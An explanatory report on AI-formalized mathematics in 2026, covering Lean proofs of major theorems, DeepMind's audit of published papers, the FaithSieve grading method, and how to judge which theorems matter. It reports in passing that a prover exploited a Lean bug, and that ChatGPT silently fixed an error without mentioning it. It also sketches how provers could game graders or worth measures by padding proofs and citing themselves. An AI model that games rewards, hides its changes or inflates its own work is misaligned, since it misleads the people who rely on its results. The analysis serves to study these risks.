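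Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages, so the formal version has roughly 100,000 lines for every page. This is partly because machine-written code is wordy, and partly because Lean needs a proof of each theorem that Wiles could cite. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, not the modern proof he is formalizing himself. The formal proof also required developing whole theories, including Fontaine theory (a set of tools from number theory) and part of Barry Mazur's work on elliptic curves. The theorem was the last one left on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 formalization challenges, a benchmark that had lasted 20 years.

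Running the code takes extra work. Buzzard had to borrow a machine to compile it, and he recalls on Xena that before his first attempt he put it in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

The Fermat proof is not the largest Lean project. In October 2026 de Moura gave these sizes:

| Library or project | Lines of Lean | Size relative to Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 1 |
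| Tau Ceti | Over 3 million | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Over 13 million | 5 |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory | Over 50 million | 20 |
| Proposed mathematical libraries | Over 1 billion | 400 |

Mathlib took nine years to reach its size under human review. AI-reviewed collections grow much faster. Lean's package index once listed Lean Pool at 129 projects and about 900,000 lines, and Ilin later reported 211 projects and more than three million lines.

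Line counts are a rough guide to content. For one formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* gives about 120,000 lines, while other counts run from 200,000 to 500,000. But the number of lines does affect how much work rechecking takes. The first Riemann proof has 17 million lines and needs a 62-gigabyte export. At that ratio, a library of a billion lines would need an export of about 3,600 gigabytes, and anyone who changed one lemma would have to export and recheck all of it. De Moura wants a way to recheck only what has changed, as well as more compact export files in a binary format.

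### Which fields Lean covers

Mitchell Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician*, a guest post on Buzzard's blog, that Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial portion of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. The gaps are in definitions that researchers take for granted, such as the cycle class map in geometry and most of the sporadic groups in algebra. Auguste Poiroux, who helped launch the company Math Inc., told Scientific American that many areas still lacked the building blocks and that his company's system could not yet formalize proofs in them.

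An AI system can build the missing theory, as Claude did for Fermat. People can also do this, with AI writing the code. Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz put the core theory of Banach lattices, a branch of analysis Taylor works in, into a Lean library within two months and then taught others to contribute.

The quicker way is to assume the missing theorem as an axiom. The resulting proof is conditional, since it shows only that the new result holds if the assumed theorem does. Google DeepMind used this method to formalize thousands of papers in fields that Mathlib barely covers.

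### What one mathematician can do

Taylor knew no Lean until the autumn of 2025, when he took a course taught by his collaborator Jaume de Dios Pont. He says he was probably the worst student in the class, with little programming experience and several missed lectures. But once AI models could write the code, about ten hours of class time was enough for him to check confidently that his own papers had been formalized correctly.

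De Dios Pont suggested in February 2026 that they try it on their joint papers, and within a month two of the papers were in Lean. The process was then far from trivial and the code was extremely poor. Both had improved greatly by November, and more than a dozen people in Taylor's research community had verified papers of their own. Another collaborator, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March and has since produced several million lines of code.

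Taylor uses Lean during his research as well as afterwards. A paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations typically divides into five or six nearly independent parts that must fit together at the end. If the authors formalize each part as they finish it, they can rely on it and take more risks with the rest. Taylor lets a model formalize everything when he only wants to know whether a theorem is correct, but guides the definitions and statements himself when he wants to see how a proof or a field fits together. He thinks the deepest understanding comes from formalizing by hand to Mathlib's standard.

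He is an enthusiast with expert friends and a subscription to a leading AI model, so his account shows what is possible more than what is usual. It still helps show how much work remains for people. Reading Lean statements about one's own theorems takes far less training than writing Lean proofs. Authors also already know what the statements are supposed to mean, which makes the job easier for them than for a referee seeing the theorem for the first time.

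### Google DeepMind's audit of published papers

In early December 2026, Google DeepMind released without an announcement Lean versions of nearly 28,000 papers, most of them recent work in mathematics and computer science. Its Gemini 4 model wrote most of the Lean versions. Reading the collection at one paper a day would take 76 years, as 新智元 points out in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026).

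Gemini tried to prove each paper's results in Lean. When it could not prove one, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check that. *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* (Noles) counts 27,939 papers, of which 1,109 (4 percent) have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". The share is 2.1 percent in mathematics and 5.9 percent in computer science. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* (miho) gives a smaller total of 25,031 papers but a similar share of refutations. It adds that 75 percent of the papers carry lesser remarks, for example about differences in wording.

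These are not counts of authors' errors. The project's own site, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, states that Lean's kernel has checked the formalizations and that none contains `sorry`. It also warns that the faithfulness of the formal statements, the way the code states the theorems it cites, and the remarks about the papers are all experimental and need human verification. Each paper's record is labeled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", and the second label means that nobody had yet asked the authors.

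A small rate of mistranslation could account for all 1,109 refutations. If Gemini had turned the main results of 4 percent of the papers into false statements, there would be about 1,118 refutations even if no author had made a mistake. Studies of other AI translators have found much higher error rates on research mathematics. The refutations therefore do not establish that any particular share of the literature is wrong.

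Code without `sorry` can also depend on theorems that haven't been formally proved. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) explains that when a paper relies on a known theorem that has no formal proof in the library, the code may assume the theorem as an axiom, which the project calls a "megatheorem". Logically, this leaves the same gap as `sorry`, although each paper's record lists its megatheorems so that readers can examine them. Misstating a megatheorem could do more damage than misstating a paper's own result, because a false axiom could let Lean prove false conclusions in every paper that uses it.

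Some of the objections look substantial. In a paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems assumed that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data, reaches a smallest value. Gemini gave an example of one that keeps falling towards 0 without reaching it, as 1/x does when x grows. It then added the missing condition and proved corrected versions of the theorems.

miho describes two more serious cases from peer-reviewed publications. A 2025 article in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* states that certain averages approach 1, but in Gemini's counterexample their real part stays at 1/2, which is impossible for numbers approaching 1. Gemini repaired that argument by another method, but it also raised further problems in the paper that it could not fix. The other case is a paper at ICALP 2026, a computer science conference. Its authors add a rule to a system of proof rules and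 credit the larger system with more power. Gemini objects that the added rule already follows from the original ones, which would undermine three of the paper's claims. In both cases, experts still have to confirm that Gemini understood the paper.

One author, Zeilberger (2026), publicly confirmed an error on 8 December. He wrote that the formalization of one of his papers had revealed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and supplied an easy fix. He found both the mistake and the correct argument obvious in hindsight. He suspects the referees missed the mistake because they believed the lemma, which is true, and read the passage a little too quickly. He finds some of the Lean code sloppy but calls projects of this kind "undeniably useful".

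Zeilberger's lemma was true, so there was nothing to refute. Mistakes like his would appear among the lesser remarks, which cover three-quarters of the papers and will attract much less attention than the 1,109 refutations. His case also shows that an AI translator can report a faulty step as well as repair it. When ChatGPT formalized the wrong factorization of a cubic polynomial, it corrected the mistake without mentioning it in the Lean proof. Gemini also corrected Zeilberger's step, but left a note that he could compare with his paper in a few minutes.

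### Marking proofs in prose

The 2025 IMO offered a direct comparison between formal and written proofs, since AI systems solved five of the six problems with each. IMO coordinators marked Google's written solutions by the contest's standards, and OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions. ByteDance and Harmonic used Lean, whose kernel checked their proofs.

Grading a written proof measures different things from checking a proof in Lean, which gives no credit for partial progress or clarity. None of the gold-medal results depended on an AI grader, and a year later the organisers of First Proof still relied on human referees.

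*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models can take over such marking. It used written proofs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and 200 university-level problems. Experts labelled each proof as correct or marked the first step that made it unreliable. Six newer models then read each proof once and had to give the same kind of answer.

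The table shows how often each model agreed with the experts about whether a proof was correct ("verdict") and how often it also named the right step if the proof was wrong ("exact"). The last row shows the researchers' own system, which adds evidence from Lean.

| Grader | Olympiad, verdict | Olympiad, exact | University, verdict | University, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
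| Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6% | 57.7% | 75.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 76.5% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.4 gave the wrong verdict on 41 of the 350 proofs of olympiad problems. It correctly rejected another 56 but marked the wrong step as the error. The second mistake matters little for a contest score, but an author who received such a report would waste time defending a sound step while the real error stayed in the paper.

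These figures are dated, since both the graders and the prover, GPT-4o, are several versions behind the leading models of December 2026. GPT-4o's mistakes were probably cruder than those a current system makes in a long argument, so better graders may also face errors that are harder to find.

### How FaithSieve adds evidence from Lean

Having an AI system prove the theorem in Lean would not test the written argument. Suppose a student writes, about a whole number n, "n² is even, so n is divisible by 4, so n is even." A good prover would quickly confirm that the conclusion follows from the first claim, but the middle claim is false, as n = 2 shows.

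FaithSieve therefore checks small steps separately. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of transitions, each with the assumptions available at that point and the remaining goal. It scores every transition from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. Running Lean on all of them would take too much computation, so the system concentrates on the earliest transition that scores above 0.6 and a few before it.

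Each selected transition becomes a claim to check. For the student's first step, the claim is "if n² is even, then n is divisible by 4." If the proof splits into cases, the claim may be that the cases cover every possibility. A calculation that involves only numbers goes to an ordinary algebra program. For anything else, a model writes a Lean statement, and a separate check compares its meaning with the original claim. The faithfulness score is

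S = √(P × C) × H

where P measures how well the Lean statement keeps the assumptions, C how well it keeps the conclusion, and H how well it matches overall. All three lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the translator weakens "divisible by 4" to "divisible by 2", which would let Lean prove the statement and hide the student's error. The assumptions are intact, so P might be 1, while C might be 0.2 and H might be 0.5. The score is then √0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.22. A low score sends the statement back for revision.

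Once a statement passes, an AI prover tries to prove it, or to disprove it if the step looked suspicious. A proof is evidence for the step, and a disproof is evidence against it. If the prover runs out of time, the result is inconclusive, because a failed search does not show that a claim is false. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is no such step, a language model makes the decision based on all the evidence.

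Wang and colleagues also used the olympiad problems to test which parts of the system help. The full system with GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer on 285 of the 350, compared with 253 for GPT-5.4 alone. A version that reviewed the small steps in prose, without Lean or the algebra program, got 257, so most of the improvement for GPT-5.4 came from the formal and numerical evidence. The much smaller Qwen model gained mainly from having the proof divided into small steps.

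When the researchers relaxed the faithfulness check, GPT-5.4's total fell from 285 to 248, five problems below its result without Lean. That five-problem difference could be chance, but the fall of 37 is much larger. Checked proofs of the wrong statements had cancelled out the benefit of checked proofs of the right ones. The faithfulness score is itself a judgement about meaning, so FaithSieve reduces how much marking depends on such judgements but does not remove the need for them.

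This method also covers only part of mathematics. FaithSieve was right about all 40 linear algebra proofs but gave the exact answer for only 60 percent of the 30 convex analysis proofs. The researchers leave geometry, combinatorics and definition-heavy university subjects for future work.

### Masullo's 940-page draft

Informal checking can be fast. Readers reported problems in Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis within about eight hours. According to Torres, Ravi Vakil had posted the draft a year earlier than he had planned, and the readers found the problems "with the assistance of different AI models".

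Nobody had to translate anything into Lean, and no library had to contain Masullo's definitions. Most mathematicians could not have formalized the draft in eight hours.

Rejecting the proof was an easier task for the models than accepting it would have been, because a grader can reject an argument by finding one bad step. An expert can then read the passage the model points to and decide whether the objection is right, without relying on the model. If the models had reported no problems, readers would have learned much less, because they would have had to trust the models' judgement of all 940 pages. The reports are more credible because they came from several readers using different models, though a reported problem may be a misunderstanding or a gap that the author can fill.

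### Using a model as a filter and Lean for the verdict

Lean tends to be more useful for confirming proofs, and AI graders of written proofs for rejecting them. If Lean accepts a proof of a faithfully formalized statement, the theorem is settled, but a failure to formalize a proof may mean only that a definition is missing or the prover is too weak. An AI grader can often give a good reason to reject a written proof in any field it can read, but its approval is weak evidence that the proof is correct.

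Even if an AI grader is usually right, most of the proofs it accepts can be wrong when few of the proofs it grades are correct. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 proofs, of which only 20 are correct, and the grader correctly judges 90 percent of the correct ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones. It accepts 18 correct proofs and 98 wrong ones, so fewer than one in six of the accepted proofs are correct. A journal could not publish on that basis, but somebody who planned to formalize the accepted proofs would have 116 to work on instead of 1,000, and would lose two correct ones.

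Prose grading becomes riskier when the prover can keep trying. If a grader passes a wrong proof with probability f, and its mistakes on different attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k wrong proofs gets through is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

For f = 5 percent and k = 50, this is 92 percent. In practice an AI grader's mistakes are not independent, because it tends to miss the same kinds of error. That can protect it from a prover that never produces those errors, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever increases the reward. A prover trained against a prose grader could learn to cover gaps in its proofs with confident phrases like "a standard argument shows".

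Training against Lean carries a similar risk. DeepSeek's prover, for example, exploited an error in Lean's front end. Once somebody finds such an error, Lean's developers can correct it, and anyone can rerun the program on old proofs to see which ones fail. Developers can also train a better AI grader for written proofs and rerun it, but the new grader will have weak points of its own.

For training on competition problems, where Lean's coverage is good and a system like AlphaProof makes millions of attempts, the kernel is the safer source of rewards. In fields that Lean doesn't yet cover, developers have to use AI graders of written proofs or human graders. FaithSieve suggests a compromise for those fields, in which a grader sends the steps that Lean can express to the kernel and marks the rest as unchecked. People would then need to read only the steps that neither the kernel nor the grader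 had settled, though those steps are likely to contain the newest and least familiar mathematics.

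## Who decides which results are worth proving

Even with a perfect grader of formal and written proofs, people would still have to decide which theorems deserve their attention. For example, 7¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1 is even because a product of odd numbers is odd and adding 1 makes it even. Changing the exponent to 1,001, 1,002 and so on gives endlessly many theorems that nobody needs, though a kernel will accept a proof of each one.

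A proof checker's kernel accepts a valid proof of a fact about 7¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1 just as it would accept a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Users can also measure a proof's length, but length is a poor guide to a theorem's worth. Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that a routine calculation can need a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. Logical implication doesn't rank theorems either, because any two proved theorems imply each other.

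A machine could list every consequence of the axioms. Allen Newell and colleagues described this method in 1957 as a baseline for automated reasoning and called it the "British Museum algorithm". According to Gangloff, it produces almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics.

### Questions that people had already chosen

AI systems had little need to judge which results were worth proving in 2026, because their best-known successes answered questions that people had already chosen. The Clay Mathematics Institute put the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem on its list of seven Millennium Problems in 2000. Paul Erdős spent decades posing the problems now used to test AI provers. Gangloff describes the year's AI contributions as pursuing fixed objectives within a relatively fixed set of concepts.

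AI systems choose smaller questions while working on a large one. Each intermediate theorem that Claude proved for Fermat's Last Theorem was worth proving if it helped with the next step. But that standard depends on a target, and people had supplied it centuries earlier.

The lists of famous open problems are getting shorter. Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) names P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Many less famous problems remain open, including nearly all the vetted Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra attempted. But provers solve the easier problems first, and a small field may not have many.

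*Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026), by a doctoral student at Cornell, describes this happening in queueing theory. At a conference in early June 2026, most people thought AI could not yet solve interesting problems in the field. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.6 proved one of the field's better-known conjectures for Harlev on the first attempt. Mathematicians reward whoever solves a known problem first, so an ambitious researcher has an incentive to solve as many as possible with AI and spend little time on the writing. Once some people do this, others have to follow or lose the credit. Harlev spent three weeks with an adviser making one AI-assisted proof clear, and began to worry that somebody else would publish first.

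Mathematicians disagree about whether AI companies should work on these problems. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 survey replies, asks the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. Its main concern is human understanding rather than a shortage of problems. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should not preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

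Answers also lead to new questions. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians have long tried to lower the exponent. According to the blog Computational Complexity, Google DeepMind lowered it to 2.37117 in August 2026 and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. The obvious next question was whether 2.25 could be improved. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Lance Fortnow, had planned to start believing that it could not if nobody improved it within 35 days. It had not occurred to him that anyone would prove this. By the end of November OpenAI had proved that 2.25 cannot be improved by methods that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

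A program could generate the question "Can this bound be improved?" for almost any new bound, so such questions will not run out, but somebody has to decide which bounds matter. Inventing a concept that opens a new field is harder, and the AI successes of 2026 are weak evidence about whether AI can do this, because they did not require it.

### Limits on how much people may submit

Institutions have responded to the growing number of papers mainly by limiting submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of its previous two editions. Since then, submissions to two similar conferences have risen sharply in a year, by 50 percent at SODA and 66 percent at ITCS. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the problem to AI tools that let people make progress on important questions without understanding them or knowing why anyone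 studies them.

For 2027, STOC therefore allows each author at most five submissions. The papers are public and carry their authors' names. An author must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should explain why the results are interesting. Authors may use AI to prepare the talk but have to give it themselves. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

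The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would read about 50. Watching every video once, at 20 minutes each, would take 555 hours. The video may discourage people from submitting work they can't explain, though an author could read an AI-written script aloud.

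A limit of this kind leaves some of the ranking to authors. An author who has written eight papers must decide which three to leave out, and so does part of the committee's job. Authors know their work well, but they also want it accepted, and the limit doesn't stop an author whose only paper is worthless from submitting it.

A group of theory faculty has proposed a similar approach to hiring, Fortnow reports on the Computational Complexity blog. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. They would then test how well the candidate understands those three, for example with a talk at the blackboard. Fortnow asks why it took AI to make departments put quality before quantity.

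arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post papers before journals review them, began limiting submissions on 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had doubled in two years, from 20,569 to 40,363, and that September's papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. It allows two submissions a month, but the blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so co-authors can take turns.

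In October arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. One month of data is not enough to show whether the author cap slowed the growth.

The limit also affects researchers with a lot to report. A lone author with five papers would need three calendar months to post them. STOC's original call for papers required authors to put every submission on arXiv, but the organisers later decided to publish the papers themselves.

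Mathematics journals appear to have changed less. In September, Harlev's examples of new submission quotas came from machine learning. A month later, in *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) was still urging journals and conferences to require authors to describe their use of AI in detail. Such a description helps a referee judge who did the work, but does little to show whether the theorem was worth proving.

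Other proposals concern what mathematicians should reward. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which records the conclusions of 32 mathematicians, recommends giving credit for new questions, conjectures and research directions as well as for explanation. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) goes further and would give a paper no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The paper might still earn credit for choosing the problem or creating a concept. But AI tools improve so quickly that a paper could lose much of its credit between submission and publication. Fortnow suggests that AI may soon be able to propose research questions too, in which case choosing a problem would earn nothing under Guo's rule.

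### Programs that judge interest

Programs have chosen their own mathematical questions since the 1970s. Gangloff describes Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician of 1976, which rated a concept partly by its number of examples and its links to concepts already rated interesting. It rediscovered the prime numbers. A later program, Graffiti, kept a conjecture only if its earlier conjectures did not imply it. Another, HR, scored its ideas for novelty, surprise, applicability and ease of understanding.

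People wrote those standards by hand. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues had a language model write the rating programs instead. Their system kept the programs that led it to discover the most concepts, but people still chose that goal.

The makers of these systems can compare the results with what mathematicians have proved, but this favours conventional ideas. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) uses a language model to grade conjectures generated from the opening of a paper against a theorem that appears later in it. A conjecture quite different from that theorem, but not clearly bad, will often get 0.5, the equivalent of a C. A system could therefore lose marks for a conjecture that is better than the theorem. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), which presents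 a conjecture-generating agent called HypothesiX, acknowledges that judging novelty and significance often still requires people.

Gangloff tested rankings against choices that mathematicians had already made in Mathlib. Contributors list the main results at the top of each file, curators keep lists of important theorems, and some theorems have names. Gangloff measured features of each theorem's statement and proof, and trained a model to combine them. For comparison, Gangloff also used Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024, as a judge. The table shows how often each method ranked a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same field, where guessing would score 50 percent.

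| Ranking method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Depth of the chain of results it rests on | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Language model that sees only the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| All features available once the proof exists | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
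| Those features and the language model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

These scores are well above chance, and a newer language model might improve them. They are less impressive when good theorems are rare. If one main result is mixed in with 999 other theorems from its field, a method that scores 81.3 percent will on average rank 187 of the others above it, so a person would still have a long list to read.

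The rankings also reproduce existing taste, because the model learned from earlier selections. Gangloff attributes the language model's advantage on curated lists to its knowledge of the canon, which consists of the results that mathematicians teach and treat as landmarks and does not yet include new theorems.

In a harder test, a language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 selected theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. The features' apparent success at picking out the originals depended on the surrounding text in Mathlib, which authors had written to lead up to those theorems. Without that text, the features ranked the original first in 33 percent of groups, compared with 21 percent for guessing. Even this small gain did not carry over to new kinds of variant. A model trained on other kinds, without features that directly revealed how a variant was made, ranked a dull special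 case above the original 84 percent of the time.

Studies comparing AI judgements with experts' have had mixed results. Gangloff cites a 2025 study by Mishra and colleagues in which language models did not reliably match people's views of how interesting mathematical problems were. A 2024 study by Gu and Krenn covered research ideas more generally. In that study, GPT-4o ranked an idea that experts found interesting above one they did not about 67 percent of the time.

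More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and graded their output by the standards it applies to people. In November 2026, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

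Epoch's tasks did not involve choosing theorems, so this evidence is indirect. But if a system both generates conjectures and decides which to keep, preferring its own output would be a serious fault, because it could fill a library with its own work and rate that work highly.

### How a system could game the measures

Like a faulty proof checker, a measure of worth invites reward hacking. The people who wrote Mathlib were not trying to score well on Gangloff's features. A system in training would be, and each of the usual measures offers an easy way to do it:

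| Measure | Why it might indicate worth | How a system could raise its score |
|---|---|---|
| Later use | Other proofs need the result | Write many further results that cite it |
| Long proof, short statement | The result is hard to reach | Pad the proof or choose a tedious calculation |
| Compression | The result makes other proofs shorter | Make the other proofs needlessly long first |
| Links between fields | Few people could have seen the connection | Join unrelated facts into one theorem |

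Compression is perhaps the most appealing of these, because a good lemma really does save work. Suppose a lemma takes k lines to state and prove, and saves d lines in each of u other proofs. The total saving is

ud − k

A 40-line lemma that saves 15 lines in each of ten proofs saves a net 110 lines. But if the same system writes all ten proofs, it can repeat a 15-line passage in each one and then collect a reward for removing it. Even without deliberate padding, a system scored on compression could earn a lot of credit for shortening its own proofs, because machine-written proofs tend to be wordy.

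Links between fields can be measured by the entropy of the results that a proof cites. If a share pᵢ of them comes from field i, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The measure is 0 when all the results a proof cites come from one field, and 1 when half come from each of two. The theorem "101 is prime, and two tosses of a fair coin both give heads a quarter of the time" would score 1 if its proof cited equally many results from number theory and probability, even though its two halves are unrelated. Gangloff found that theorems mathematicians select do tend to draw on several fields, but measuring how far apart those fields were added nothing to the predictions.

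Combining measures makes them harder to game. The theorem about 101 and the coins would lose points for having a long statement and a short proof. But a system can search for statements that score well on the combined measure, and the experiment with dull variants suggests that it would find some. Gangloff proposes adding a record of how long a problem has been open. That would be much harder to fake, but it helps only with existing problems, since new ones have no such record.

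Even with an accurate measure, there could be too many papers to read. In *A new type of paper mill*, Dolores-Cuenca (2026) imagines one program mass-producing meaningful questions and others trying to answer them. If the programs answered 1 percent of a million questions, they would produce 10,000 papers, all on worthwhile subjects. Readers are already struggling with far fewer results. Aaronson (2026) wrote that he would have given one new result the amazement it deserved had he not been so "overstuffed" with other breakthroughs.

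### Letting later use decide

Perhaps nobody has to judge in advance which results are worth proving. Journals and archives could accept every correct result and wait to see which ones people use. Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's limit partly because it makes the amount of science that enters the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. Storage is cheap, and AI search tools could find a useful lemma in an archive that no person would browse.

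History gives this view some support. Juhász notes that people developed large parts of mathematics because they found it beautiful or challenging, and that many of the results later had practical applications. Someone judging strictly by usefulness might have rejected those results.

Gangloff's results support judging definitions by their later use, but not theorems. Once the model had a theorem's other features, adding how often later proofs used it did not improve the predictions. For definitions, later use was the best guide, scoring 67.7 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for the features available at the start and 54.9 percent for the language model. Among 7,577 definitions in Mathlib in July 2024, those early features also added nothing to a forecast of future popularity based on how much people already used each definition. Gangloff therefore suggests that an AI system should keep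 a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it makes possible.

Authors are also not especially good at predicting which of their results others will use. In another part of the study, Gangloff looked at which results in arXiv papers were cited by number in later work. One method ranked results by whether the authors stated them in the introduction and whether they called them theorems or lemmas. It placed a cited result above an uncited one only 62.5 percent of the time. Part of the reason may be that people also cite technical lemmas that they need but do not find interesting.

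How often a result is used is also an imperfect measure of its worth. A good result may go unused because few people read the paper, while a famous author's result attracts attention whatever its merits. If AI systems write most new proofs, they will also produce most of the citations, so citation counts may no longer reflect what people value.

Waiting to see which results turn out to be useful is also harmless only when the decision can be postponed. Somebody has to choose a conjecture before an AI system spends days of computing on it. A conference has a fixed number of talks to give out. Fortnow notes that university departments tend to fill a vacancy when they have one, because they may not have it the following year. They may therefore have to judge a candidate more than a decade before the candidate's theorem becomes useful.
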